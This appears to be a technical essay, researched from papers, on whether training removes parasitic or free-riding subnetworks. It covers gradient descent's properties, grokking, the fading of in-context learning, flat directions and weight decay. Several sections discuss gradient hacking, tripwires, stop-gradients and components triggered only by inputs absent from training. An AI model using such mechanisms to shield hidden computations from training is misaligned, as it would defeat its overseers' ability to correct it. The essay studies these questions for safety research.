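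Random mutation works better than the exact gradient at this saddle. If a mutation changes both weights independently, half of all mutations move them in the same direction and lower the loss, whereas the exact gradient is zero and gives no direction to move in.

### Millidge's five properties in practice

Millidge attributes the difference between gradient descent and weaker optimisers to five properties of gradient descent: it is simultaneous, maximal, stateless, first-order and infinitesimal. These properties hold to different degrees in real training, and some matter more to the argument than others.

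Common optimisers preserve the first property, that every weight receives its own slope and moves in the same step, better than the others. It holds for all the weights they train, except where something cuts off a component's gradient. This is also the property that defeats the two-module scheme, because both copies can move at once.

Millidge uses "maximal" to mean that each update follows the direction of steepest descent. Steepest descent changes each weight in proportion to its slope, so a component with a tiny slope gets a tiny correction. Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides the average of a weight's recent slopes by their typical size, so a weight with a small but steady slope can move as fast as one with a large slope. Adam therefore departs from steepest descent, which makes it less "maximal" in Millidge's sense but can make it better at eroding a weak parasite. The argument here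 depends on separate pressure on each component, which methods other than steepest descent can also supply.

Plain gradient descent is also stateless, because each update depends only on the current weights and data. Millidge infers that a component cannot make up for raising the loss now by lowering it later, or be preserved because it was useful in the past. Momentum and Adam do carry state. With a common momentum setting of 0.9, each gradient continues to affect later steps, and its total effect is ten times the first movement. But this state only summarises past gradients and doesn't record how useful each component was, so a component's usefulness a thousand steps ago does not protect it now.

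Adam's memory can still shield a component. Suppose a weight has a steady slope of 0.01, except for a single step when the slope is 1. With the usual settings, that step raises Adam's record of the weight's typical slope size from 0.01 to about 0.033. Once the immediate effect of the spike has passed, the ordinary slope produces updates about a third as large as before, and this reduction fades over a thousand steps or so. The protection is hardly worth the disturbance, but a brief spike can slow later erosion.

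The last two properties, being first-order and infinitesimal, concern threats. Since the slopes leave out both interactions between weights and the shape of the loss farther away, Millidge concludes that tripwires cannot deter gradient descent, which will set one off and then optimise away the consequences. The two modules that started slightly apart support only the first half of this conclusion. The tripwire did not prevent the large step that made the output collapse, but training could not repair the collapse because the slopes it needed were gone. A tripwire can therefore still do damage in real training, where steps are finite.

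Millidge's proposals are also in some tension. He suggests second-order methods, which use curvature information, as a remedy for components that survive in flat, poorly conditioned regions. These methods account for at least some interactions between weights, so using them partly gives up the fourth property to speed up erosion.

### When the model influences its own data

Millidge restricts his argument to data that the network cannot affect. By his account, this covered how most foundation models learned in January 2023. But it excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model acts, receives rewards and learns from the results, and supervised learning that selects new examples according to the model's outputs. In both cases, a component can produce outputs that change later data in ways that strengthen that component.

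Suppose an agent chooses between two doors, with a reward of 1 behind the left door and 0.5 behind the right. A parasite biases the agent towards the right. If $q$ is the probability of choosing left, and a single number (the input to the usual S-shaped curve) controls that probability, the slope of the expected reward with respect to that number is

$$0.5\,q\,(1-q)$$

At $q = 0.5$ the slope is 0.125. If the parasite has already pushed $q$ down to 0.001, the slope is about 0.0005, which is 250 times smaller. The agent also tries the left door only about once in a thousand attempts, so it rarely collects the experience that would correct the bias. Both effects weaken the pressure against the parasite, and neither requires it to have any knowledge of training.

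Credit assignment still partly works, since the exact gradient points the right way. But in the supervised examples the data kept exposing the parasite however strong it became, while in reinforcement learning the parasite's success makes it less exposed. This restriction matters more now than when Millidge wrote. Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* describes reinforcement learning as a way to teach language models new skills after their initial training, and the original argument does not apply to that stage.

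### How much of the contrast with random mutation survives

Buckman also disputes the sharp contrast between gradients and evolution. He writes that, under certain assumptions, evolution becomes gradient descent in the limit, because the expected change in any trait follows the gradient of fitness. He sees backpropagation as a much more efficient way to calculate the same update.

Whitelam (2026), in *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?*, derives a result of this kind for a simple algorithm. A parent network produces $M$ offspring, each with a small random change to every weight, and the best offspring replaces the parent unless the parent is better. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) had already treated a search that accepts any mutation that does not raise the loss, which is the case of a single offspring. When the mutations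 are small, with standard deviation $\sigma$, the change in a weight $\theta_i$ per generation is approximately

$$-\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{1}{|\nabla L|}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i} + \text{noise of variance } \frac{\sigma^2}{2}$$

Here $|\nabla L|$ is the length of the whole gradient. On average, random mutation and selection move the weights in the same direction as gradient descent, even though the procedure never computes a gradient. Whitelam checked this on a network with 241 weights that learned to reproduce part of a sine wave. The average loss over 480 runs followed the prediction until the gradient became small compared with the effect of the mutations. The formula can also fail at critical points such as the saddle above, where the gradient is zero.

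So when mutations are small, both methods push in the same direction on average. The accepted mutation at the start of this section strengthened the parasite, but the expected change over many mutations weakens it. Millidge's prediction about genetic algorithms is then a claim about how long a parasite would last.

In a million-weight network whose slopes are all of similar size, each weight moves along its slope by about $0.0004\sigma$ per generation, while random noise moves it by about $0.7\sigma$. If the slopes stayed constant, the steady movement would overtake the random movement only after about three million generations, so a weak parasite could drift upward for much of that time.

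Whitelam argues that the overall slowdown can be far smaller than the number of weights suggests. He finds that the ratio of the fall in loss from one gradient step to the fall from one generation is about $2\pi$ times the sum of the loss's curvatures divided by the largest curvature. In neural networks, a few directions are strongly curved and most are nearly flat. If the $k$-th largest curvature is proportional to $k^{-1.3}$, the steep end of the range he cites, the ratio never exceeds about 25, however many weights there are. At the shallow end, $k^{-0.8}$, it is about 2,000 for a billion weights. Whitelam calls this a scaling argument and not a proof, since it assumes that the curvatures are fixed and positive. The argument also applies only to the total loss, which can fall quickly while a parasite that has little effect on it hardly changes.

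Noise has the opposite effect on components that are merely useless. The idle weight $v = 7$ in the first section's example has zero gradient, so gradient descent leaves it unchanged. Under random mutation with $\sigma = 0.01$, its typical drift after a million generations is about 7, as large as the weight itself. Mutation would gradually destroy a useless computation. Gradient descent is therefore better than random mutation at removing a weak parasite but worse at removing a harmless free rider.

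Much of the two-module protection's apparent success comes from the size of the mutations. A mutation of 0.3 in one module far exceeds the combiner's tolerance. If mutations instead change both modules independently with a standard deviation of 0.001, the penalty for disagreement is usually smaller than the change in their average, and roughly 40 per cent of the mutations improve the output. The protection guards against large uncoordinated changes, whether they come from mutations or from gradient steps, as they did at a learning rate of 0.1.

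Separate transmission remains a difference in kind, but it does not distinguish gradients from mutation in general. Whitelam's algorithm copies one whole genome at a time, so no part can leave more copies than the rest, and the t haplotype could not spread in it. In the mouse example, the haplotype lowers its carriers' fitness and still becomes more common, so the expected change runs against the fitness gradient. Buckman's equivalence requires fair transmission, which an ordinary training update has automatically but meiosis only approximates.

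## What measurements of training show

In the three-weight network of the second section, training followed the exact gradient, and no weight ever moved in a direction that raised the loss. In real training, minibatches, larger steps and momentum can cause such moves. In *LCA*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured how often this happens, using a method they call Loss Change Allocation.

### How often parameters move the right way

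The method multiplies each parameter's movement in a training step by the slope of the loss for that parameter:

$$A_{t,i} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}(\theta_t)\,\bigl(\theta_{t+1,i} - \theta_{t,i}\bigr)$$

The movement comes from an ordinary minibatch update, but the slope is computed on the whole training set. Lan and colleagues say that parameter $i$ helped at step $t$ if $A_{t,i}$ is negative, meaning that its movement lowered the loss, and hurt if $A_{t,i}$ is positive. Adding the values for all parameters gives approximately the change in the loss at that step, and adding those sums over all steps gives the change over the run.

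The approximation is poor when steps are large, because the slope changes during the step. In one of Lan and colleagues' networks, the simple formula overstated the total fall in the loss by almost 1,200 per cent. They therefore used a weighted average of the slopes at the start, middle and end of each step, which reduced the error in that network to less than 0.04 per cent.

The experiments used four small networks, with between 84,000 and 1.4 million parameters. Two learned to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and two to classify small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. None of the runs used L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights that has much the same effect as weight decay, so the results concern only the loss gradient. The table gives the percentage of parameters that helped in an average step, excluding those with no effect.

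| Network and data | SGD with momentum | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 57.8 | 55.8 |
| LeNet, MNIST | 54.0 | 51.8 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 50.7 | 50.3 |
| AllCNN, CIFAR-10 | 51.1 | 50.2 |

When the fully connected network was trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on minibatches, and without momentum, 53.7 per cent of its parameters helped in each step on average. The parameters that helped changed from step to step, and most helped in about half of the steps and hurt in the other half.

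The argument's third premise is therefore true of the network as a whole, but barely true of a single parameter at a single step. A parasite whose slope keeps the same sign would still erode, though unevenly, because steady movement eventually overtakes noise, as it does with random mutation. Suppose a weight moves steadily downhill by one unit per step, plus random movement with a standard deviation of 50 units. It moves downhill in only 50.8 per cent of steps, but the total steady movement catches up with the accumulated noise after 2,500 steps and is twice as large after 10,000.

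Many of the wrong movements also have a harmless explanation. In the ResNet trained with SGD, the average weight reversed direction about every seven steps. Lan and colleagues found that momentum was carrying many weights back and forth across a local minimum. Such a weight lowers the loss as it moves toward the minimum and raises it as it moves away, even if it stays close to its best value.

In the fully connected network, about a fifth of the parameters had no effect in a typical step. Most of these were attached to pixels that are black in every MNIST image, so changing them could not affect the training loss. They are a real counterpart of the idle weight in the first section.

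### Layers that raised the loss over a whole run

Lan and colleagues also added up the allocations within each layer. In the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with SGD, the first and last layers raised the loss over the whole run, and every other layer lowered it. The pattern held over ten runs, with p-values below 0.0001 for each layer.

A parameter can raise the loss on balance over a whole run, giving it a positive total allocation, only because other parameters move too. If it moved alone, its total allocation would equal the change in the loss, which is negative whenever training succeeds. Suppose a weight starts at $x = 0$, the minimum of the loss $\frac{1}{2}kx^2$, with $k = 10$. It moves to $x = 0.1$, which raises the loss by 0.05. The other weights then change so that $k$ falls to 2, which lowers the loss by 0.04. When the first weight returns to zero, it lowers the loss by only 0.01. Its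 total allocation is $+0.04$ even though it ended where it began, and the other weights have a total of $-0.04$.

Lan and colleagues propose that something similar happens to the last layer if it responds later than the other layers, because they flatten its valley before it can come back down. To test this, they used momentum to vary the last layer's delay from nine steps down to zero, and left the other layers at nine. A delay of $n$ steps corresponds to a momentum of $n/(n+1)$, so with a momentum of 0.9 the information in an average update is nine steps old. As the delay fell, the last layer changed from hurting to helping, and its total allocation changed almost linearly with the delay. The neighbouring layers helped less and eventually began to hurt.

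Lowering momentum also makes a layer's steps smaller, which might have caused the change by itself. But in another experiment, Lan and colleagues cut the last layer's learning rate tenfold, which reduces its long-run movement about as much as removing momentum does. The layer's allocation was then close to zero, the value for a frozen layer, whereas removing the delay made the layer help a lot. The timing explanation therefore looks reasonable for this network.

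Freezing the last layer at its random starting values improved both the training loss and the test loss. Freezing the first layer in the same way stopped it from raising the loss, but the layers next to it then lowered the loss less, and the overall result was no better. Training the first layer until it stopped lowering the loss and then freezing it did not help either.

The pattern varies between networks. In both of the main MNIST networks trained with SGD, every layer helped. In AllCNN, the last layer hurt under SGD but not under Adam, and freezing it raised the loss. So a layer's allocation doesn't reliably predict whether freezing that layer would improve the network.

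### Movement and presence

A layer that hurts in this sense need not be a parasite, because Loss Change Allocation measures the effect of a layer's movement, not of its presence. Training improved when the last layer of the ResNet stayed at its random initial values, but the network still needed that layer to turn its internal results into ten class scores.

The two measures can even have opposite signs. The table applies both to the three-weight network, whose loss is $\frac{1}{2}(w-1)^2 + \frac{1}{2}(vh)^2$.

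| Component | Movement during training | Total allocation | Effect of deleting it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parasite that erodes | $vh$ falls from 0.2 to 0 | $-0.02$ | none |
| Parasite that stays | $vh$ remains at 0.2 | 0 | loss falls by 0.02 |
| Useful weight that drifts | $w$ goes from 1 to 0.9 | $+0.005$ | loss rises by 0.495 |

When changes in the loss are allocated across the network, a free-riding subnetwork that erodes is credited with helping, because its decline lowers the loss, while one that doesn't change receives no allocation. A survey of free riders would therefore also need deletion tests, which measure how removing a subnetwork affects the loss.

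Measurements on transformers, the type of network behind current language models, are less extensive. Zhu, Li and colleagues applied the method to two translation models in *Understanding Learning Dynamics for Neural Machine Translation* (2020). To save computation, they estimated the slopes from fresh minibatches instead of the whole training set. On a small sample of 10,000 sentences, this ranked the parts of the network in nearly the same order as the full calculation (rank correlation 0.905). The last layer of the decoder, the half of the model that writes the translation, contributed more than the other decoder layers, and the tables of word representations contributed very little.

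Zhu and colleagues report no layer that raised the loss overall. But they used the simple formula without the halfway correction, and that formula overstated the fall in the loss by 75 to 4,250 per cent in Lan and colleagues' networks. An error in that direction could make a layer that raised the loss appear to lower it, so the translation results are weak evidence that transformers lack such layers.

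*Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (2026) labels two layers of a 30-layer language model "anti-layers" that harm performance, and proposes pruning them or resetting them to random values. These layers would count as parasites only if they raise the training loss, since training doesn't push against harm that appears only on other text.

### Grokking and the removal of memorised solutions

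Training sometimes builds a second solution to a task that the network can already perform. The older circuit is then unnecessary, so whether it disappears is evidence for or against the claim that training removes what is useless. Researchers often describe the relation between the two circuits as competition, but the weights change only through the loss gradient or weight decay.

The best-known cases come from grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but learns to answer new examples only much later. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, where sums wrap around after 112 as hours do on a clock. They used 30 per cent of all possible pairs of numbers for training and applied strong weight decay. The network soon answered every training example correctly, but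 its accuracy on the remaining pairs approached 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

Nanda and colleagues reconstructed the network's calculation and found that the general solution represents numbers as rotations around a circle, using only five frequencies. By deleting either those frequencies or everything else, they tracked the general and memorised solutions separately. The network first memorised the training examples, then built the rotation circuit while the memorised solution was still in place. Test accuracy jumped only in a later phase, which they call cleanup, when weight decay removed the memorising components.

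The removal was not quite complete. At the end of training, deleting the 95 per cent of frequencies that the general solution does not use slightly improved performance. In one such test, replacing the network's scores with those predicted by the rotation method lowered the test loss from $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ to $4.7 \times 10^{-8}$. Both losses are tiny. They were measured on examples outside the training set, so the remnants may not have raised the training loss.

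*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) explains why weight decay favours the general circuit over the memorising one. On the training data, both circuits raise the correct answer's logit, the raw score that the network converts into a probability. The cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in correct answers, so its gradient strengthens both circuits. Weight decay opposes this growth, and it penalises the circuit that needs larger weights to produce the same logit more heavily. With a large enough training set, this is the memorising circuit, because it has to store each new example separately.

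Memorisation lowered the training loss when it formed in these networks, and the loss gradient did not begin to suppress it when a better circuit appeared. It was therefore never a free-riding subnetwork, although weight decay penalised it.

Weight decay may still leave some of the memorising circuit in place. In Varma and colleagues' simplified model, the less efficient circuit can either vanish or keep a smaller share of the total strength. Suppose the two circuits' strengths must add up to 1, and the memorising circuit needs weights twice as large for the same strength. If a circuit's strength is proportional to the size of its weights, the weight-decay penalty is lowest when the general circuit has a strength of 0.8 and the memorising circuit has 0.2. If strength is proportional to the square of that size, as when two layers of weights multiply each other, the penalty is lowest when the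 general circuit has all the strength.

A network that has learned to generalise can also go back to memorising. Varma and colleagues predicted that this would happen if they continued training on a much smaller dataset, because memorising it would take less weight than generalising. They then observed this and named it ungrokking. Training selects the circuit that needs less weight for the current training data, even if the other would be more useful elsewhere.

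*A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) describes grokking as competition between a dense subnetwork and a sparse one. The network had 1,000 hidden neurons and learned a parity task, in which it received 40 inputs, each $+1$ or $-1$, and had to return the product of three particular inputs without being told which three. Before grokking, its predictions depended on a large part of the network. Afterwards, six neurons reproduced all its predictions in three of the five runs, and eight did so in the other two. The weights of these neurons grew quickly just before grokking. The weights of the neurons that had been active during memorisation shrank, and most of the network's neurons ended with weights near zero.

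Merrill and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, and their choice of loss supports this. The loss on each example is $\max(0, 1 - yf)$, where $y$ is the correct answer and $f$ is the network's output. Once $yf$ exceeds 1, both the loss and its gradient are zero. When this holds for every training example, only weight decay can still change the weights, so without it training would stop and the dense network would remain. The same competition took place when they made the decay ten times weaker.

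Nanda and colleagues found no grokking when they trained without any regularisation. But this doesn't show what would happen to a memorised solution if a general circuit formed beside it without weight decay. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which studies related mathematical tasks, suggests that decay probably drives both the formation of the general circuit and the later removal of the memorised solution, so removing decay may prevent the general circuit from forming. Explicit regularisation also isn't always necessary for grokking. Nanda and colleagues cite an argument by Thilak and others that an instability in the optimiser can have a similar effect.

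Weight decay can also destroy the general solution. In *To grok or not to grok* (2023), networks under extremely strong decay learned their task, then fell back to random guessing on both training and test data as their weights shrank towards zero.

### Neurons that stay small

In grokking the unused neurons shrink, but they do not have to. Pinson (2026), in *It's not a Lottery, it's a Race*, studies how networks with one hidden layer come to rely on a few of their neurons when the equations contain no weight decay. Each neuron starts with random weights, and early in training a group of neurons may turn towards the same useful direction. Let $a$ be the size of a neuron's incoming weights multiplied by the size of its outgoing weights. Early in training, $a$ follows approximately

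$$\frac{da}{dt} = \lambda\,\gamma \cos(\delta)\,a$$

where $\lambda$ is the learning rate, $\delta$ is the angle between the neuron's incoming weights and the useful direction, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly the remaining errors call for that direction. The growth is exponential, so small differences in the angle have large effects. By the time a perfectly aligned neuron has grown a thousandfold, a neuron with a cosine of 0.8 has grown about 250-fold, and one with a cosine of 0.5 only about 32-fold, if the angles stay fixed.

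As the best-aligned neurons grow, they reduce the network's errors. This lowers $\gamma$ for the whole group, so the other neurons stop growing while still small. Pinson calls this a race between the neurons. This race explains why engineers can often prune small weights after training with little loss of accuracy.

The losing neurons stay near their initial values. The loss gradient determines which neurons grow, but it doesn't remove the rest, and once the network succeeds at the task, the gradient that would have moved them disappears. A losing neuron that has little effect on the output can therefore persist as a free rider. In Merrill and colleagues' network, weight decay kept shrinking such neurons after the network had stopped making errors.

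Pinson tested the theory by training networks of 250 neurons to separate two groups of CIFAR-10 photographs. When the initial weights were very small, a neuron's early alignment predicted its final size well. In that setting, many neurons also ended up pointing in almost the same direction, and training kept all these duplicates. Merging them reduced the network to 150 neurons and raised the loss by only 0.1 per cent. With more ordinary initial weights, merging did affect the loss, and the exponential growth was less distinct. These are small networks with a single hidden layer, so the numbers may not carry over to larger models.

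### In-context learning that appears and then fades

Some transformers learn in-context learning and then lose it with further training, even without weight decay. In-context learning is the ability to use information in the current input to perform a task, without changing any weights. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained 12-layer transformers on sequences of handwritten characters with labels. The network had to label the last character. It could copy the label of a matching character earlier in the sequence, or remember the label from training, since each kind of character always had the same one.

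In the test for in-context learning, the characters had new labels, chosen at random for each sequence, so memorized labels were no help. In-context learning appeared and later faded, while the training loss kept falling and the network relied increasingly on memory. Most of these runs lasted 50 million steps, whereas earlier experiments with the same settings had stopped after 500,000, too soon to see the decline.

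In-context learning faded without any regularisation. A moderate L2 penalty made it last for as long as the experiments ran, whereas weight decay made memorisation fade in the grokking experiments. Singh and colleagues infer that in-context learning needed smaller weights than memory did. With a stronger penalty, in-context learning also faded, but memory did not replace it.

The loss gradient therefore removed the ability, probably through competition. Wider networks, which have more room for internal information, lost the ability more slowly. When Singh and colleagues trained separate networks on tasks that allowed only one strategy, the extra room consistently improved memory but not in-context learning. This suggests that the wider networks kept in-context learning longer because it competed less with memory for space.

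Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found where in a two-layer transformer in-context learning competed with the strategy that replaced it. The later strategy was a hybrid in which the network remembered which label belonged to each character, but could use that memory only when the correct label appeared somewhere in the sequence. Both strategies used the same second layer. In the first layer, the attention heads, which move information between positions in the sequence, switched from attending to the previous item to attending to the current one.

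Exchanging layers between copies of the network saved at different times confirmed this. Earlier copies given the second layer from the end of training behaved almost as before, except those saved at the very beginning. Fixing the first layer at its state from a chosen moment stopped the network's behaviour from changing after that moment.

A small mathematical model in the same paper shows what the competition does. Reduced to single numbers, and with the shared second layer already correct, its loss is

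$$L = \bigl[(1-a)^2 + \mu\bigr](1-d)^2 + \alpha\,a^2 d^2$$

Here $a$ is the strength of the in-context strategy and $d$ is the strength of its replacement. $\mu$ makes the in-context strategy slightly worse even at full strength, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for having both strategies at once. Once $d$ reaches 1, the first term is zero whatever the value of $a$. If $\alpha$ is also zero, the slope with respect to $a$ is zero, so training doesn't remove the old strategy even though it has become useless. If $\alpha = 0.1$, the slope is $0.2a$, and at a learning rate of 0.1 each step removes 2 per cent of the remaining $a$.

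In this model, interference makes a superseded circuit raise the loss, so the loss gradient erodes it even without weight decay. The interference penalty is an assumption that Singh and colleagues added to represent the pressure on the first layer to serve one strategy or the other. Their transformer experiments did not test whether deleting the fading in-context circuit would have lowered the training loss.

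In the model, setting $\mu = 0$ removes the in-context strategy's disadvantage, and since that strategy develops faster, it should win and persist. Singh and colleagues approximated this by making the matching character in the sequence an exact copy of the character to be labelled, which made the match easier to find. As predicted, in-context learning then persisted in the two-layer network, and it showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer one during the run.

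*Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024) reaches a different result in another simplified model. Without regularisation, the attention weight behind in-context learning keeps growing, though ever more slowly, and the ability doesn't fade. An L2 penalty on that weight can make the ability fade once the network has memorised enough of the data. In the 2023 experiments, weight decay on the attention layers alone did not prevent the fading, but decay on the layers that probably store memorised labels, or on those that process the images, reduced it. Both sets of results suggest that weight decay tends to weaken whichever strategy depends on the weights it shrinks. In-context learning faded without weight decay only in the 2023 experiments, perhaps because the simplified model leaves out the interference that occurs when two strategies need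 the same attention heads.

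## Components with no gradient

A flat direction is a change to the parameters that leaves the training loss unchanged. Gradient descent follows the slope of the loss, so it can't weaken a component that only flat directions would weaken. Real training uses minibatches and finite steps, so how long such a component lasts depends on the source of the flatness.

### Three kinds of flatness

If the loss on each training example is flat with respect to a component, no minibatch gives that component a gradient, so sampling noise doesn't move it either. The idle weight $v = 7$ in the first section is one such component.

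Alternatively, the loss may be flat only on average. Suppose a weight has a slope of $+0.1$ on half of the examples and $-0.1$ on the other half. The average slope is zero, but training on one random example at a time with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weight up or down by 0.01 at every step. The weight's typical distance from its starting value grows with the square root of the number of steps, reaching about 0.1 after 100 steps and 1 after 10,000. This drift has no consistent direction, but it gradually destroys a useless computation, as random mutation would.

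Finally, the slope may be zero only at a single point. *Challenge* (Larsen and Kwa, 2023) asked readers to construct a gradient hacker or prove that none can exist under the post's conditions. In a comment, James Payor gave the extreme example of a fully connected network whose weights and biases are all zero. With ReLU units, the slope is zero for every hidden weight on every example. As Thomas Larsen replied, on most datasets the network would not return to zero after a small displacement. Payor noted that ordinary training starts away from zero to avoid this.

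### Where missing gradients come from

Suppose a ReLU unit computes $h = \max(0, x - 2)$ and adds $vh$ to the network's output, and $x$ never exceeds 1 in training. Then $h$ is always zero, so $v$ gets zero gradient. The weights inside the unit also get zero gradient, because the ReLU function is flat at these inputs. Researchers call such a unit dead, but it would output 3 at $x = 5$, so it is a simple example of a computation that only inputs absent from training can trigger. A whole circuit can be idle in the same way if a unit like this one switches its output on and off.

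A dead unit can recover. Its input $x$ comes from earlier layers, which training keeps changing for other reasons, and the gradient returns if $x$ rises above 2 on some example. Many recent language models also use smoother functions than ReLU, as Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) note in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*. One of these, SiLU, still has a slope of about $-0.0004$ at an input of $-10$.

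A weight also has no gradient if its input is always zero, like the weights attached to the black pixels in the MNIST networks. Something similar happens in a language model's embedding table, which holds one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The model reads a row only when its token appears in the text, so a row whose token never appears in training receives no gradient as an input.

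Multiplying a subnetwork's output by zero also protects it. EleutherAI's summary lists this method but calls it "pretty useless", because the subnetwork then cannot affect anything else. If the zero is a trainable weight, training can also remove the protection. Take the three-weight network $y = wx + vhz$ with $w = 0.5$, $v = 0$ and $h = 0.4$. The gradient for $h$ is zero because $v$ is zero, but $v$ can still have a gradient. On an example with $x = 1$ and $z = 2$ where the error is $-0.5$, the gradient for $v$ is $-0.5 \times 0.8 = -0.4$. An update on that example alone, at a learning rate of 0.1, would move $v$ to 0.04, and $h$ would then have a nonzero gradient too.

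A stop-gradient is a software instruction that passes a value forward unchanged but treats it as a constant in the backward pass. Unlike the other cases, it lets a component affect the loss without receiving a gradient. If the designers of the three-weight network placed a stop-gradient on the product $vh$, a parasite with $vh = 0.2$ would keep the loss at 0.02 indefinitely. The argument's first premise would hold, since the loss depends on the parasite, but the second would fail.

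However, the designers have to put that instruction there. EleutherAI considered whether a network could learn a substitute, such as a staircase function, but it was not obvious how training would produce one or keep it stable. Reinforcement learning on language models already contains something similar. The model's outputs become discrete tokens before it reads them back, and ordinary gradients don't pass through the choice of tokens. Credit still reaches the weights that made the choice, because the reward makes the chosen tokens more or less likely.

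### The exposure dilemma

Without a stop-gradient, a free-riding subnetwork that raises the loss generally gets a nonzero gradient, so backpropagation can weaken it. Backpropagation can't weaken a subnetwork that has no effect on the loss for any training input, but such a subnetwork does no harm on those inputs.

For a component that feeds directly into the output, a short proof shows that harm implies a slope. Multiply all its outgoing weights by a factor $s$, so that $s = 1$ is the present network and $s = 0$ deletes the component. With squared error or cross-entropy, the loss $L(s)$ is convex, meaning that its graph never falls below any of its tangent lines. Applying this to the tangent at $s = 1$ gives

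$$L'(1) \;\ge\; L(1) - L(0)$$

The right-hand side is the amount by which deletion would lower the loss, so the slope is at least that large. In the three-weight network with its original parasite, deletion lowers the loss by 0.02 and the slope is 0.04.

The proof doesn't cover components deeper in the network, because later layers can make the loss non-convex in $s$. A harmful component there could sit on a plateau or at a local minimum. Even a nonzero slope doesn't guarantee that training will remove the component, since the rest of the network may compensate first.

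Larsen and Kwa's challenge asks for a network that reads its own weights as input. Training must return the weights to a chosen setting after any small displacement, even though a better setting exists. Some of the network's internal activations must also compute the gradient of the loss. In the comments, John Wentworth suggested taking a network with a suitable local minimum and adding a layer that estimates the gradient but doesn't connect to the output. Another commenter, abhayesian, objected that this layer's parameters would be free to vary. Moving them would not change the loss, so training would not return them to the chosen setting.

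Larsen had meant the layer to be connected. He argued that even a very weak connection would expose the layer to training, because a layer that computes the gradient must represent the correct answer. Training would then make the network output that answer through the connection, and the gradient hacker would become an ordinary useful component. Wentworth proposed fixing the layer's parameters by hand, which protects them only by removing them from training. The thread discusses particular constructions and doesn't prove that all of them fail.

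The main exception to the dilemma is a component that acts only on inputs outside the training data. If the dead unit above has an outgoing weight of 10, it adds 30 to the output at $x = 5$ but doesn't affect the output on any training example. The loss gradient can't build such a component while the training data lacks the inputs that activate it. The component may be left over from the random starting weights, in which case it is unlikely to do anything coherent. More seriously, earlier training may have built it on data that later training no longer includes.

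### Noise that pulls neurons to zero

Gradient noise doesn't always cause aimless drift. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) studies sets of parameter values that stochastic gradient descent never leaves once it enters them, whichever minibatches it draws. In one such set, a neuron's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights are zero, as in Payor's network. In another, two neurons have identical weights.

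Noise can also pull a network into these sets, because the noise weakens as the network approaches them. Suppose each step multiplies a weight by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. One step of each kind multiplies the weight by $1.5 \times 0.6 = 0.9$, so after 50 of each it is at about 0.5 per cent of its starting value. The average over all possible runs still grows by 5 per cent per step, because a few runs draw 1.5 unusually often and reach very large values.

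Chen and colleagues prove a condition for this collapse in a single neuron with output $w_2\,\sigma(w_1 x)$, trained on data $(x_i, y_i)$ with random noise of size $\zeta$ added to the labels. The neuron tends towards zero, once it is close enough, if

$$\frac{\sigma'(0)\,\eta\,\zeta^2}{2} > \frac{\left|\sum_i x_i y_i\right|}{\sum_i x_i^2}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma'(0)$ is the slope of the activation function at zero. The right-hand side measures how useful the neuron could be. Enough noise can therefore remove a slightly useful neuron, even though this raises the loss.

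This changes the prediction for a parasite with two equal links. Under exact gradient descent, each halving of its strength takes twice as long as the last. In Chen and colleagues' model of a two-layer linear network, a component with nothing useful to learn typically fades at a rate of at least $\eta\zeta^2$ per unit of time. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\zeta = 0.5$, its typical strength halves every 280 steps or fewer, approximately. So noise can finish removing a parasite that the average gradient would only partly remove. Noise doesn't do this to a dead unit, because no example influences it.

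Chen and colleagues found large groups of neurons with nearly identical weights in two trained image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. Higher learning rates usually left fewer independent neurons, while the effects of batch size were more complicated. But neurons that have merged in this way are still in the network, and together they may still do useful work.

### What weight decay does to idle components

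Weight decay can shrink a component that has no gradient at all. In the common decoupled form, each step multiplies a weight by

$$1 - \eta\lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the decay coefficient. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, an idle weight halves about every 23,100 steps. If a component's effect is the product of two idle weights, the effect halves about every 11,600 steps. This is far slower than the one per cent per step in the first section's example.

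If the designers use an L2 penalty instead, idle weights decay much faster under Adam. Adam rescales the penalty's gradient as it would any other, so a weight with no other gradient moves towards zero at close to the full learning rate, at least at first. At a learning rate of 0.0003, an idle weight of 0.3 would lose most of its magnitude within about 2,000 steps.

Learning rates usually fall during a run, and decoupled decay slows with them. At a tenth of the original rate, the half-life in the example becomes 231,000 steps. Many runs follow a cosine schedule, in which the rate falls along half a cosine wave. If the rate reaches zero, the last tenth of the run supplies less than 0.2 per cent of the total decay, so a component that becomes idle during that tenth keeps almost all its strength.

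Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, tested the formula on tokens that never appeared in training. They trained small language models for 3,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.003 and a decay coefficient of 0.1. All 500 unused input rows shrank as predicted, to about 41 per cent of their original size. The rows stayed at their normal size without decay on the embeddings.

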